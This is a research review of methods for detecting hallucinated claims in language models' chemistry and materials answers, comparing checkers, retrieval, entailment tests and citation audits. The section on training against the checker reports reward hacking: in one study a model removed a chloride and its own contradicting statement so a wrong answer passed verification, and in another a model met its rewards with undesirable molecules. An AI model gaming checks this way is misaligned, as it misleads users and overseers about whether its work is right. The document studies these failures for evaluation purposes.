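The twelve task variants included generating a molecule from a description, describing a molecule, finding the starting materials for a product, and editing or optimising a molecule. Chem-R fabricated 22.6% of its claims, compared with about 14% for the most faithful of the four models.

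The table shows Chem-R's 3,300 responses to the task of writing a molecule from a description. The figures for wrong answers are approximate and calculated from the reported totals.

| | No fabricated claim | At least one fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Answer exactly right | 28% | 13% |
| Answer wrong | 37% | 22% |

Fabricated chemistry claims appeared in about 37% of the wrong answers and 32% of the right ones, so a detector that flagged every response containing one would have had an AUROC of about 0.53. The correlation between the fabrication score and correctness was below 0.02 in absolute value on this task, and about −0.04 and −0.05 on two others.

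A checker might do somewhat better in ordinary use than in the study. The study excuses a claim that a molecule contains a certain group if the reference molecule has that group, even when the model's answer leaves it out. A user has no reference molecule, so the checker would compare the claim with the answer and flag the mismatch. The answer would be wrong in every such case because it lacks a group that the correct molecule contains.

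Semantic entropy did not separate the more faithful models from the others. Its average ranged from about 1.07 to 1.37 across five models (the four released ones and a retrained version of Chem-R), while their overall hallucination scores differed several-fold. These averages do not show how well entropy would flag individual responses. For most tasks, entropy measured variation in the final molecule, which can stay the same even when a model invents different groups in its reasoning each time.

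The four models are small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, but larger ones also give right answers with faulty steps. In *From Answers to States*, eight leading models filled in a fixed template of reasoning steps, which a rule-based program checked. When asked whether two SMILES strings represent the same molecule, GPT-5.2 was right 90.7% of the time, but only 23% of its responses passed the basic chemical checks at every step. At least two-thirds of its responses therefore had a right answer and a failed step. The standard is strict, since one bad step fails the whole response.

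### Whether the answer depends on the claims

A model can make a false claim in its reasoning and still give the right answer if it does not use the claim. To test this, Li, Ren and colleagues took responses with right answers, changed the reasoning, and had the model write the answer again. The table shows the results for about 4,950 of Chem-R's responses on three tasks.

| Change to the reasoning | Right answers that became wrong |
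|---|---|
| Replace group names with synonyms | 2.3% |
| Replace group names with wrong groups | 7% |
| Replace all the reasoning with another molecule's | about 30% |

The team also made the same kind of change to the question. Among the 669 correct answers with results for both changes, a wrong group in the reasoning made 5.1% incorrect, and a wrong group in the question made 41.3% incorrect. Across models and tasks, these rates ranged from 1% to 11% for the reasoning and from 16% to 78% for the question.

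Part of this gap is expected. A model that follows the question should change its answer if the question now asks for a nitrile instead of a carboxylic acid, and it should ignore a wrong group in the reasoning that contradicts the question. But this does not explain the whole gap, because changing a group in the reasoning that the model had worked out itself, rather than copied from the question, also had almost no effect on the probability of the right answer.

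The reasoning still matters, because replacing all of it changed far more answers than replacing only the group names. Some of the useful content is in the pieces of SMILES that Chem-R drafts while working towards an answer. When Chem-R had written such a draft and answered correctly, replacing the draft with a valid but wrong structure made 11.4% of the answers wrong, compared with 5.7% for wrong group names. Most of these drafts contained only part of the molecule, and corrupting those had about the same effect. Hiding the draft did less damage than corrupting it, so the wrong structure must have led the model towards wrong answers.

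ChemDFM-R, another of the four models, drafted SMILES in only 8% of its correct responses. An analysis suggested that the words that most affected its answers were the names of scaffolds and the positions of groups.

A chemist should therefore be careful about treating the reasoning as evidence for the answer. Naming only correct groups is only weak evidence that the molecule is right, and an invented group is a weak reason to reject it. The claims about groups still need checking if anyone plans to use them, for example to choose a purification step that relies on an amine. Draft structures may be more informative about the answer. A program could test whether each fragment appears in the final molecule, but the study did not try this as a detector.

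### Training a model to satisfy the checker

Li, Ren and colleagues also used the checker to train Chem-R further. Results from Chem-R's earlier training suggested that rewarding only correct answers would not reduce fabrication. Llama 3.1 8B, the general model Chem-R was built from, fabricated 34.7% of its claims. Training on worked chemistry examples reduced this to 22.1%, but reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers left it at 22.6%. Such a reward is the same for two responses with the same answer, even if one contains more fabricated claims.

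The new reward for each response was

*r* = 0.1*F* + 0.4*A* + 0.4(1 − *H*/100) + 0.2*G*,

where *F* is 1 for the correct format and *A* is the score for the answer, which drops to zero if the reasoning contains any fabricated claim. *H* is an overall hallucination score from 0 to 100. *G* rewards naming groups that the checker can verify, and reaches its maximum of 2 with five verified groups and no fabricated ones. Without *G*, a model could avoid fabrication by saying nothing checkable.

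A correct answer with five verified groups scores the maximum of 1.3. Adding a sixth, fabricated group lowers the score to about 0.82, mostly because the answer loses the 0.4 given for being correct.

After training on 80,000 examples, the model fabricated 4.3% of its claims, and its accuracy did not fall. Between 84% and 91% of its responses, depending on the task type, had no fabricated claims. This was a single training run on one model, and the team calls it a proof of concept.

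The same checker supplied the reward and measured the improvement. It doesn't penalise false claims about mechanisms or false claims in wording it doesn't recognise. Training might therefore have shifted some of the model's errors into those kinds of claims, but nobody has measured whether this happened.

In one sign of a shortcut, the retrained model wrote its complete answer during the reasoning in 22% of responses, up from 14%. The team suggests that the model may commit to a structure early so that its later claims match it. Because the checker accepts any group found in the model's own answer, this would reduce fabrication even when the answer is wrong. The model also depended more on its drafts, since corrupting them now made 31.9% of its right answers wrong.

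Other studies show that a model can satisfy a checker without solving the problem. In *MolLean*, Li and Bian (2026) had models write their reasoning as a series of formal steps, such as adding an atom or asserting that a molecule has 25 carbons. A program checked every step, and the model could revise a rejected attempt up to eight times. With Qwen3.6-27B, this method outperformed ordinary written reasoning on all twelve tasks. For example, accuracy in writing molecules from descriptions rose from 18.1% to 33.1%.

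The later revisions mostly helped attempts pass the checks. The table compares results after two and eight revisions.

| Task | Passed, 2 revisions | Passed, 8 revisions | Right, 2 revisions | Right, 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule from description | 67.3% | 79.0% | 31.1% | 33.1% |
| Starting materials for a product | 57.4% | 88.2% | 20.4% | 20.8% |

Some of the starting materials marked wrong may be workable, because only the recorded ones counted as right. The problem is clearer in one of the descriptions, where the model first proposed the correct salt but the program rejected it because the two ions are not bonded to each other. The model then removed the chloride, along with its own statement about how many chlorides there should be, and the program accepted the wrong answer.

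After all the revisions, 2,608 of the 3,300 answers to the description task passed every check, but 1,533 of those were wrong. Of the 692 that still failed, 675 were wrong. The final checks therefore detected wrong answers with a precision of 98% but a recall of only 31%. They worked much better when the model had to write a molecule with given numbers of atoms, because the program could check that whole requirement. In that task, 444 of the 467 answers that passed were right.

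Training can have a similar effect. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, 2025) trained ether0, another of the four models, with rewards from RDKit and other programs. On some open-ended tasks, the model met the stated requirements with molecules that contained undesirable substructures. The team filtered out those answers, but the substructures came back, so they later added a separate reward for molecule quality.

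A language-model grader can also misjudge what it does check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of reference graders rejected 19–28% of the points that a model newly earned from a strong grader on science questions. This share did not grow during training, so the model did not increasingly exploit the grader's mistakes.

Two tests would help settle the question for the retrained Chem-R. The team could leave some functional groups out of the reward and see whether the model also invents those less often. Chemists could also check every claim in a response, including claims about mechanisms and properties, without knowing which version of the model wrote it.

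### Scoring descriptions of molecules

Another approach compares a model's text with a reference text instead of a structure. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage*, propose a score called Mol-Hallu for answers to questions about molecules. It relies on a list of 97,219 scientific terms. About half describe structure, and most of the rest describe properties, uses and natural sources. A term in the answer earns full credit if it appears in the reference answer, and can earn credit if it appears in a longer description of the molecule.

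The score, where higher is better, combines the precision of these terms with that of the other words. The weight on the terms is the square root of the share that are wrong, so it is already 0.5 if one term in four is wrong. The score also accounts for how much of the reference answer the model covered.

Ordinary measures of text similarity mostly count shared words, so they can miss serious errors. In one example, the reference named two plants that a compound comes from, and the answer kept the sentence but replaced the plants with "pentahydroxy" and "benzoate". Three standard similarity measures scored the answer at 79–88%, while Mol-Hallu scored it at 43%.

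| Model | Mol-Hallu score | Word overlap (BLEU-2) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 60.1 | 52.2 |
| MolT5-small | 59.0 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.7 | 32.1 |
| MolT5-base | 44.7 | 50.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 25.6 | 18.6 |

Answers from MolT5-small and MolT5-base have about the same word overlap with the reference answers, but their Mol-Hallu scores differ by 14 points, so Mol-Hallu measures something that word overlap misses. Li, Lv and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ hallucinate more. The evidence for this is weaker, because those models' word overlap was also lower. Mol-Hallu partly rewards matching the reference's wording, so a longer or differently worded answer would lose points even if it were entirely true.

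These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the team's experiment on where the errors come from may be of more lasting interest. Many questions included both the drug's name and its SMILES string. Removing the name or replacing it with a misleading one lowered accuracy by about 21%, while removing the SMILES string lowered it by about 5%. The models were mostly recalling facts about names, as ChemDFM did in the tests by Saadi and Wang.

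Mol-Hallu compares models on questions with known answers. It needs a reference text, so it cannot check answers to new questions. It can also penalise a true statement that is missing from the reference, for example that a molecule has a benzene ring.

In *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, Cook and Masala (2026) had three models describe 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds, then checked the descriptions with three programs. RDKit tested claims about rings, properties and 21 functional groups against each compound's structure, a second program checked the grammar, and a third looked up terms in DrugBank, a database of drugs.

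A high grammar score did not mean that the chemistry was correct. Llama 3.1 8B got a perfect grammar score for a description that misidentified acetic acid as formaldehyde. TxGemma, a model for drug research, identified the compound correctly but scored 0.81 for grammar.

The most detailed figures are for LogP, which measures how strongly a compound prefers an oily solvent to water. Each one-unit increase means a tenfold stronger preference for the oily solvent.

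| Model | Outputs with a LogP value | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| TxGemma 9B | 94.2% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 2.7 |
| MolT5 | 0.1% | 4.2 |

An error of 2.6 LogP units means the predicted ratio of the compound's concentration in octanol to its concentration in water is off by a factor of about 400. RDKit estimates LogP from the structure, so the check could mark a correct measured value as wrong, but its estimates usually differ from measured values by much less than 2.6 units.

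Cook and Masala do not report how often the models invented functional groups, so their results cannot be compared with Chem-R's 22.6%. Their checker also accepts names that differ by up to three letters, to allow for variations in spelling. "Amide" and "amine" differ by one letter, so the checker could confuse the two groups unless it prioritizes exact matches.

### Claims that the structure cannot settle

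Software can often check only part of a sentence about a molecule. If a model writes that a compound kills many kinds of bacteria because of its β-lactam ring, RDKit can confirm that the compound has the ring, but not that it kills those bacteria or that the ring is the reason.

| Claim | What software can test from the structure |
|---|---|
| Functional groups, rings, formula, charge | The claim itself, exactly |
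| LogP | An estimate |
| Solubility | A prediction from a trained model |
| Reaction mechanism | Whether atoms and charges balance and each atom has a possible number of bonds |
| Toxicity | Only whether a group linked to toxicity is present |
| Yield | Nothing that settles the claim |

A proposed mechanism can pass every test in the table and still not be how the reaction happens. For example, Li and Bian's program rejected a step that would have given a carbon five bonds, then accepted a revised version in which the bonds form and break at the same time. Only experiments or detailed calculations could show whether the molecules react that way.

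Developers sometimes use a trained model as the checker when no exact test exists. To reward ether0 for proposing starting materials, Narayanan and colleagues used an older neural network to predict what those materials would produce. That network was right 64.1% of the time on the team's own test of reaction prediction. A checker with that error rate would reject many good proposals and could accept some bad ones.

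Toxicity and yield also depend on facts outside the molecular graph. A dose that is safe to swallow may be dangerous to inhale, and changing the solvent or temperature can change a reaction's yield. *From Answers to States* scores yield predictions only by comparing them with yields that chemists have already measured.

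## Checking answers against papers and web text

Much of what chemists know about mechanisms, yields and new materials appears only in papers. To check a claim of this kind, a program has to find text about it and decide whether the text agrees. Most such checkers work in three steps:

1. They split the answer into separate claims and make each one complete. "It melts at 169 °C" becomes "Paracetamol melts at 169 °C", because a search program can't tell what "it" refers to.
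2. They search papers or web pages for passages about each claim.
3. They give a language model the claim and a passage, and the model classifies the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed.

Researchers call the last step an entailment test because a passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. The checker needs the label "not addressed" because a claim can be true even if the search finds no evidence for it.

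Short claims are easier to classify than long sentences, but splitting a sentence can remove a condition that made it true. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept sentences whole when checking long AI-written research reports. It labeled a whole sentence inconclusive or contradictory if any part of it was.

### A correct number for a different form of the material

Bulk iron selenide (FeSe) becomes a superconductor, losing all electrical resistance, at about 8 kelvin. Researchers have reported a transition temperature of 109 kelvin for a single layer of it on strontium titanate. Suppose a model writes, "FeSe is an iron-based superconductor. In bulk it superconducts below 109 K, so liquid nitrogen can cool it far enough." The search returns this passage, invented for the example: "The iron-based superconductor FeSe has a transition temperature of 109 K as a monolayer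 on strontium titanate."

| Claim | Correct label | Likely label from a careless checker |
|---|---|---|
| FeSe is an iron-based superconductor | Supported | Supported |
| Bulk FeSe superconducts below 109 K | Not addressed | Supported, because the material and the number match |
| Liquid nitrogen (77 K) is cold enough to make bulk FeSe superconduct | Not addressed | Supported, because 77 is less than 109 |

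If the passage also gave 8 K for the bulk material, the last two claims should be labeled "contradicted". But search programs usually cut papers into short pieces, and the two temperatures could end up in different pieces.

In *Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model*, Lu (2026) used a model to collect transition temperatures from about 26,000 papers, and the model made this mistake when it recorded 109 K for bulk FeSe. The value passed the automatic checks because the number was in the paper, the sentence named FeSe, and 109 K was below the program's 200 K limit for most materials. Lu describes the check on the material's name as the safeguard against this error, but the 109 K record is still the highest for any iron-based superconductor in the finished database.

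The program also recorded 6.5 K for FeSe from a sentence about some films that were not superconducting down to 6.5 K. For another compound, it recorded "above 40 K" as 40 K. A checker therefore has to handle negation and inequalities as well as match names and numbers.

Two other language models each checked 500 of the 3,137 records against their source papers. The first judged that the value was in the text and belonged to the right material for 93.4% of the records, and the second did so for 91.8%. Lu read the 33 records that the first model rejected, but only the models checked the other 467.

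A stricter checker could compare the claim and the passage part by part: the material, its form, the property, the value, the conditions, and whether the value was measured or computed. It would return "not addressed" whenever one of these differed or was missing. But papers often state the conditions only once, so this checker would need to read the whole paper. Lu notes that a model shown only the sentence with the value rejects correct records, because the paper may name the material elsewhere.

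### How HalluMat works

Vangala, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMat*, built a checker for text about materials science that combines all three families of detector. It runs as follows:

1. **Consistency checks.** The model answers the question several times and revises its answers at different sampling temperatures. The program looks for disagreement between the answers, contradictions within one answer, high entropy and unstable token probabilities.
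2. **Retrieval.** If the answer does badly on these checks, the program searches sources such as Google Scholar and Wikipedia. It cuts the documents into pieces and selects those closest in meaning to the question. It then ranks them by the keywords they share with the question, with more weight on rare words.
3. **Entailment test.** A language model compares the answer with the selected text and labels it as supported, contradicted or neither.
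4. **Graph of claims.** The program draws each factual statement as a point and links statements with similar meanings. It treats statements with few links as possible contradictions.
5. **Reliability score.** The program combines the results into one score. It accepts answers above 0.7, marks those from 0.5 to 0.7 for review, and classifies those below 0.5 as hallucinations.

The program searches for evidence only when an answer fails the consistency checks, so it can miss errors that a model repeats. A model that wrongly names aluminium as the lightest structural metal in every sample would probably pass. Vangala and colleagues made retrieval a fallback because access to scientific sources is limited.

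The graph has a different weakness, because similar statements can contradict each other. "Bulk FeSe superconducts below 8 K" and "Bulk FeSe superconducts below 109 K" differ by one number, so the program would probably link them. A true statement might also have no links if the rest of the answer doesn't mention its topic.

HalluMat also has a score for how much rewording a question changes the quality of the answer. For *N* versions of a question, it is the standard deviation of the answers' hallucination scores *H*:

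PHCS = √{[(*H*₁ − *H̄*)² + … + (*H*ₙ − *H̄*)²] / *N*},

where *H̄* is their mean and the sum runs over all *N* answers. PHCS stands for Paraphrased Hallucination Consistency Score. A model that is equally wrong for every wording gets 0, the best possible score.

The highest score that Vangala and colleagues report is 1.095. Five answers would give this score if two had a low level of hallucination and three a high one, with the levels coded as 1, 2 and 3 and the standard deviation calculated with *N* − 1 instead of *N*. The seventh-highest score is only 0.548, which fits three answers at one level and two at the next. So rewording seems to have changed the level much for only a few questions, perhaps because most answers were already at the worst level.

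### What the reported 30% reduction means

The test data consist of 2,629 questions about materials and 640 reworded versions, each answered once by Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, for a total of 3,269 answers. Vangala and colleagues report low hallucination in 57 answers, medium in 872 and high in 2,346, which adds up to 3,275. The six extra answers hardly affect the percentages but suggest a counting error.

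The source of the labels is a bigger problem. The team first used BERT, an older language model, to rate how similar each answer's text was to a reference answer. A correct answer can get a low similarity score if it is worded differently, and an answer with one wrong number can get a high score. The 72% of answers at the high level may therefore include many correct answers that were worded differently. The team then rated the answers again with HalluMat and compared the two sets of ratings.

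The reported accuracy of 82.2% therefore seems to measure how well two automatic ratings agree, rather than how often HalluMat is right. Putting every answer at the high level would have given an accuracy of about 72%. The reported precision of 71.2% and recall of 62.0% can't both be for that level, because the accuracy would then be only about 55%. They may be averages over the three levels.

Vangala and colleagues say that HalluMat reduces hallucination rates by 30% compared with ordinary model output. Elsewhere they describe the same figure as an improvement in factual reliability and as a gain in detecting inconsistencies. They do not report a test in which experts graded answers before and after correction. Their evaluation compares two ratings of the same answers, so the rate can fall even if the answers don't change. Changing the ratings doesn't account for the 30% figure either. If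 the two ratings agree on 82.2% of the answers, at most 17.8% changed level, so the share at the high level could have fallen by no more than about a quarter.

The 30% figure therefore does not show that a user of HalluMat would see fewer false claims. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), which contains about 8,400 claims from materials papers, offers a better way to get labels. A materials scientist judged claims with the source papers at hand. This was difficult even for an expert, because the claims covered more areas than one person normally knows well.

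### PaperQA2 and the choice of source

HalluMat checks an answer that a model has already written. Other systems search first and base their answer on what they find. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe PaperQA2, an agent that can use four tools in whatever order it chooses:

- **Paper search** turns the question into keywords and finds candidate papers.
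- **Gather evidence** selects the 30 pieces of text closest to the question. A language model then summarises each piece with the question in mind and scores its relevance.
- **Citation traversal** adds papers that cite the useful ones or that those papers cite.
- **Generate answer** writes an answer from the best summaries.

If the evidence is poor, the agent can change the keywords and search again. Accuracy was significantly lower when the team fixed the order of the steps or left out the summaries. Using summaries from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, was worse than using none.

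The team tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They chose questions whose answers appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. The options include "insufficient information", and some questions have no answer. For comparison, people who had or were studying for a PhD in biology or a related science answered a share of the questions. They had about a week, could use any online tools, and were paid according to their results. Figures marked "about" are derived from the published ones.

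| | PaperQA2 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Wrong, of all questions | about 12% | about 24% |
| No answer | 21.9% | about 8% |
| Right, of the questions answered | 85.2% | 73.8% |

PaperQA2 gave about as many correct answers as the experts and about half as many wrong ones, because it abstained more. When it did answer, it was still wrong about 15% of the time, although it had searched the literature for every question.

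Skarlinski and colleagues also had PaperQA2 write encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts graded statements from these articles and from Wikipedia without knowing which was which. The cited source supported 86.1% of the cited statements from PaperQA2 and 71.2% of those from Wikipedia. Of PaperQA2's 23 unsupported statements, 12 went beyond the sources or contradicted them. Another 10 were mainly citation errors, because a different source in the article probably supported them.

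PaperQA2 did worse on chemistry facts. When Mirza and colleagues tested it on ChemBench, searching papers did not fill the gaps in the models' knowledge. They think this is because the missing facts are mostly in specialised databases, such as PubChem and the hazardous-substance database Gestis. The chemists in their study used such databases to answer these questions. A checker limited to papers would probably also miss these facts and label many true statements about hazards or physical properties "not addressed".

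The models in PaperQA2 date from 2024. Newer models would probably read the papers better, but they still could not find a fact that the papers don't contain.

### When the checker has all the evidence

The best result for an evidence-based checker comes from questions about scientists' lives, not chemistry. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules out one of them. For example, the fact that a physicist did not formulate special relativity would rule out Albert Einstein but not Enrico Fermi.

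Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions, and the team compared several detectors on its answers. Only the last two detectors in the table had access to full profiles of the scientists.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 |
| Best detector based on internal states | 0.657 |
| Entailment test, one-sided | 0.809 |
| Entailment test, contrastive | 0.987 |

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy did little better than guessing, because the model often repeated the same mistake with confidence. Unlike the one-sided test, the contrastive test compares the evidence for the two candidates. The gap between their results suggests that having the right text is only part of the task. For the FeSe claim, a similar test would compare how well 109 K fits the passages about the bulk material and those about single layers.

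Hu, Tong and colleagues warn that the detectors cannot be compared directly, because most of them had no evidence to work with. Complete evidence is also rare outside a test. The team built the questions from the profiles, so the profiles nearly always contained the deciding fact, and the checker did not have to search for it. Each question also had only two possible answers. A user who had the profiles could give them to the model with the question, which would leave a detector almost no errors to catch. When the team did this with eight versions of leading models from four families, six made no errors, and the worst got 3.4% of the questions wrong.

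A simple calculation shows how much depends on the search. Suppose a checker is always right when it finds the deciding passage, which it does for a share *c* of the claims, whether they are true or false. It gives all the other claims the same middle score. It ranks a wrong claim above a right one unless it found no passage for either, in which case the two tie, so

AUROC = 1 − (1 − *c*)² / 2.

A checker that never misreads a passage would have an AUROC of 0.995 if it found the relevant passage for 90% of claims, and 0.875 if it found it for 50%. The retriever built by Polat and colleagues found a database record for 21% of crystals. At that rate, the checker's AUROC would be 0.69, and it would identify only 21% of the wrong claims.

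### Whether the cited paper exists

Many AI systems now add references to their answers, but a model working from memory may invent them. In *AskChem*, Yan, Martiniani and colleagues (2026) asked five systems 30 questions that require several chemistry papers to answer, then checked the DOIs, the permanent codes that identify papers. AskChem is their own index of 2.4 million claims, each stored with a DOI and a quotation from the paper.

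| System | DOIs that exist | Papers rated relevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 88.3% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with AskChem | 100% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.5 with Paperclip, another search tool | 100% | 57.8% |
| Edison Scientific's agent, from the PaperQA family | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| Google's NotebookLM Deep Research | 93.7% | 78.9% |

When GPT-5.5 used Paperclip, every DOI it gave was real, but the papers it cited were relevant less often than those it cited from memory. Checking that a reference exists is therefore a weak test of an answer. Yan and colleagues similarly say of their own index that a quotation makes a claim traceable but does not prove that the claim interprets the paper correctly.

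Programs can find most invented references. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from a materials science group that looks up each reference in Semantic Scholar, an index of over 200 million papers. The tool scores the match out of 100, weighting the title at 60%, the authors at 25% and the journal at 15%. Of 100 references known to be fabricated, it rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as genuine. Author names were the best clue, because many invented references had titles close to those of real papers. The test included no real references, so it did not measure how often the tool flags them.

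### Whether the source supports the claim

An answer may cite a real paper for something the paper doesn't contain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of 100 PhD-level research tasks, in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. The test was not specific to chemistry.

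The most detailed expert audit in materials science concerns cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions about the field. Four of the six systems tested were general chatbots with web search. The other two, NotebookLM and a system the team built, used a fixed collection of 1,726 experimental papers. The specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for qualities such as balance, completeness and support from evidence.

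NotebookLM beat the web-searching chatbots on all three of those qualities. The chatbots often cited popular articles or unreviewed preprints. Some otherwise reasonable answers cited papers unrelated to cuprates. The specialists graded whole answers, so the study did not measure the share of claims that lacked support. The answers date from December 2024, and current systems may do better.

In a smaller, more recent check, an expert on the AskChem team reviewed labels that AskChem gives to some pairs of claims from different papers. The labels show, for example, that one claim supports or contradicts the other. Of 146 labels that the expert could judge, 143 were correct. That is a good result for relations between papers, but the check did not measure how often answers written from those claims are right. No published audit seems to have had chemists check, claim by claim, the citations in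 answers from the strongest models of late 2026.

Users may not make these checks themselves. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a system that answered questions about research papers, and only one checked the citations without being asked.

### Whether the claim is true

An answer can report its source faithfully and still be wrong. In the cuprate study, some answers cited early evidence that the electrons in certain cuprates pair in a symmetrical pattern called s-wave. The collection also included papers on later experiments that changed that view, but the answers didn't mention them. An entailment test against the early papers would label the claim "supported".

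In some fields, papers often contradict one another. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to search 93 biology papers for claims that other papers contradict. It found an average of 2.34 such claims per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of those they reviewed. A checker that stops at the first supporting passage would miss these contradictions.

A source may also support a weaker claim than the one in the answer. Lu's program recorded a transition temperature of 288 K for the hydride LaH₁₀, a value that came from a calculation. One of the models that audited the database classified 38 of the 500 values as computed, but the database had marked only 23 of those 38 as computed. An answer that presented one of the other 15 as a measurement would match the database but not the paper. Lu's audit checks only whether the paper gives the value for that material, not whether the paper is right.

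In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether statements were true. Kosmos is a research agent from the makers of PaperQA2 that analyses data, reads about 1,500 papers per run and writes reports with citations. Scientists judged 102 statements from three reports without seeing the sources Kosmos had cited. They had to reproduce each result or find their own support for it in the literature. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

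| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Taken from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The audit included only 28 statements from the literature, so the true accuracy for that type could plausibly be from 64% to 92%. The interpretations were the least accurate and are also the hardest to check by entailment, since no single passage contains them. The scientists did not see the citations, so the audit does not show whether the cited papers supported the statements.

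*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. Building one would be expensive, and experts make mistakes. Huang and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check statements in their own fields, none of which was chemistry, and hid claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists classified 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every one would have scored about 80%.

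The specialists did much better when they reviewed AI checkers' verdicts and evidence. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, their accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from rechecking the claims.

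## Four detectors compared on the same claims

Studies of detectors usually use different questions and models, so their scores are hard to compare. Polat and colleagues ran four detectors on the same answers about molecular formulas, formation energies and space groups:

- The database checker is their rule-based program, which compares values with PubChem and other databases.
- The judge is a leading reasoning model that decides whether a claim is right without using any tools.
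- Sample agreement uses eight more answers to the same question, written at a temperature of 0.7. It flags a claim if the most common value appears in no more than two of the eight.
- Semantic entropy uses the same eight answers but first groups those with the same meaning. It flags a claim if the normalised entropy is above 0.44.

The team chose the two thresholds using data set aside for that purpose. In the table, P is precision and R is recall. The last row gives the precision of flagging claims at random, which equals the share of claims that are wrong.

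| Detector | Formulas, P | Formulas, R | Formation energies, P | Formation energies, R | Space groups, P | Space groups, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database checker | 51% | 92% | 55% | 31% | 20% | 69% |
| Judge | 86% | 71% | 53% | 53% | 67% | 38% |
| Sample agreement | 40% | 85% | 36% | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Semantic entropy | 31% | 93% | 51% | 57% | 27% | 20% |
| Random flags | 22% | | 31% | | 6% | |

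No detector did best on all three kinds of claim. The checker caught nearly all the wrong formulas but missed more than two-thirds of the wrong formation energies. Sample agreement caught the most wrong formation energies, but its precision was only 5 points higher than that of random flagging. The space-group figures are the least certain because the models gave only 16 wrong space groups. The two sampling methods must have covered a slightly different set of claims, because no whole number of catches out of 16 gives their recalls of 17% and 20%.

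These recall figures come from text that the models had already written. During correction, the models write new answers, and the checker can catch an error only if it can parse the new wording. Its recall was then 82% for formulas and 19% for formation energies, and it varied greatly between models. The checker caught none of Qwen3-235B's 57 wrong formation energies. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the checker missed almost all of these errors because the model wrote formulas with subscript characters, which a judge could probably read without trouble.

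### The formula results as counts

The models gave 451 readable formulas, 98 wrong and 353 right. The table applies each detector's precision and recall to these numbers. Its results are illustrative because the published rates are rounded and the detectors may not have covered exactly the same formulas.

| Detector | Wrong formulas caught | Wrong formulas missed | Right formulas flagged | All flags |
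|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database checker | 90 | 8 | 87 | 177 |
| Judge | 70 | 28 | 11 | 81 |
| Sample agreement | 83 | 15 | 125 | 208 |
| Semantic entropy | 91 | 7 | 203 | 294 |

Semantic entropy would flag more than half of the correct formulas. A model can give the correct formula when randomness is off but vary its answers at a temperature of 0.7, as in the hypothetical sotorasib example, where four of the eight answers are correct.

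The checker's 87 false alarms are more surprising, because the team graded the formulas against the same database. One likely reason is that the checker reads every claim in an answer. It may flag a formula mentioned in passing, or link a formula to the wrong substance, even when the requested formula is right.

Sample agreement caught 86% of the errors in the two rarer groups of compounds. The team had expected it to miss wrong formulas for rare compounds, because a model might repeat the same wrong formula across samples. But the most common formula appeared in fewer than two of the eight samples on average. Tan and colleagues did find many errors that a model repeated every time. Their questions mostly had short factual answers with a few plausible alternatives, while a molecular formula can be wrong in many more ways.

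### Choosing a detector by the cost of an error

Suppose a chemist looks up every flagged formula, and a missed error does as much harm as *k* lookups cost. The total cost, measured in lookups, is then

cost = number of flags + *k* × number of missed errors.

With the counts above, the cost is 81 + 28*k* for the judge and 177 + 8*k* for the checker. The two are equal when *k* is 4.8. The same calculation for the other options gives these ranges:

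| Harm from one missed error | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.2 lookups | Check nothing |
| 1.2 to 4.8 lookups | Judge |
| 4.8 to 34 lookups | Database checker |
| More than 34 lookups | Look up every formula |

A student reading for background might choose the judge, while someone about to spend a week searching for a compound in a mass spectrum should look up every formula. Sample agreement is never the best choice, because the checker catches more errors with fewer flags. Semantic entropy catches one more error than the checker but raises 117 more flags.

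The ranges also depend on the model. GPT-5.5 got about 1% of formulas wrong, so if the detectors kept the same recall and false-alarm rates, the judge's precision on its formulas would be about 18% and the checker's about 4%.

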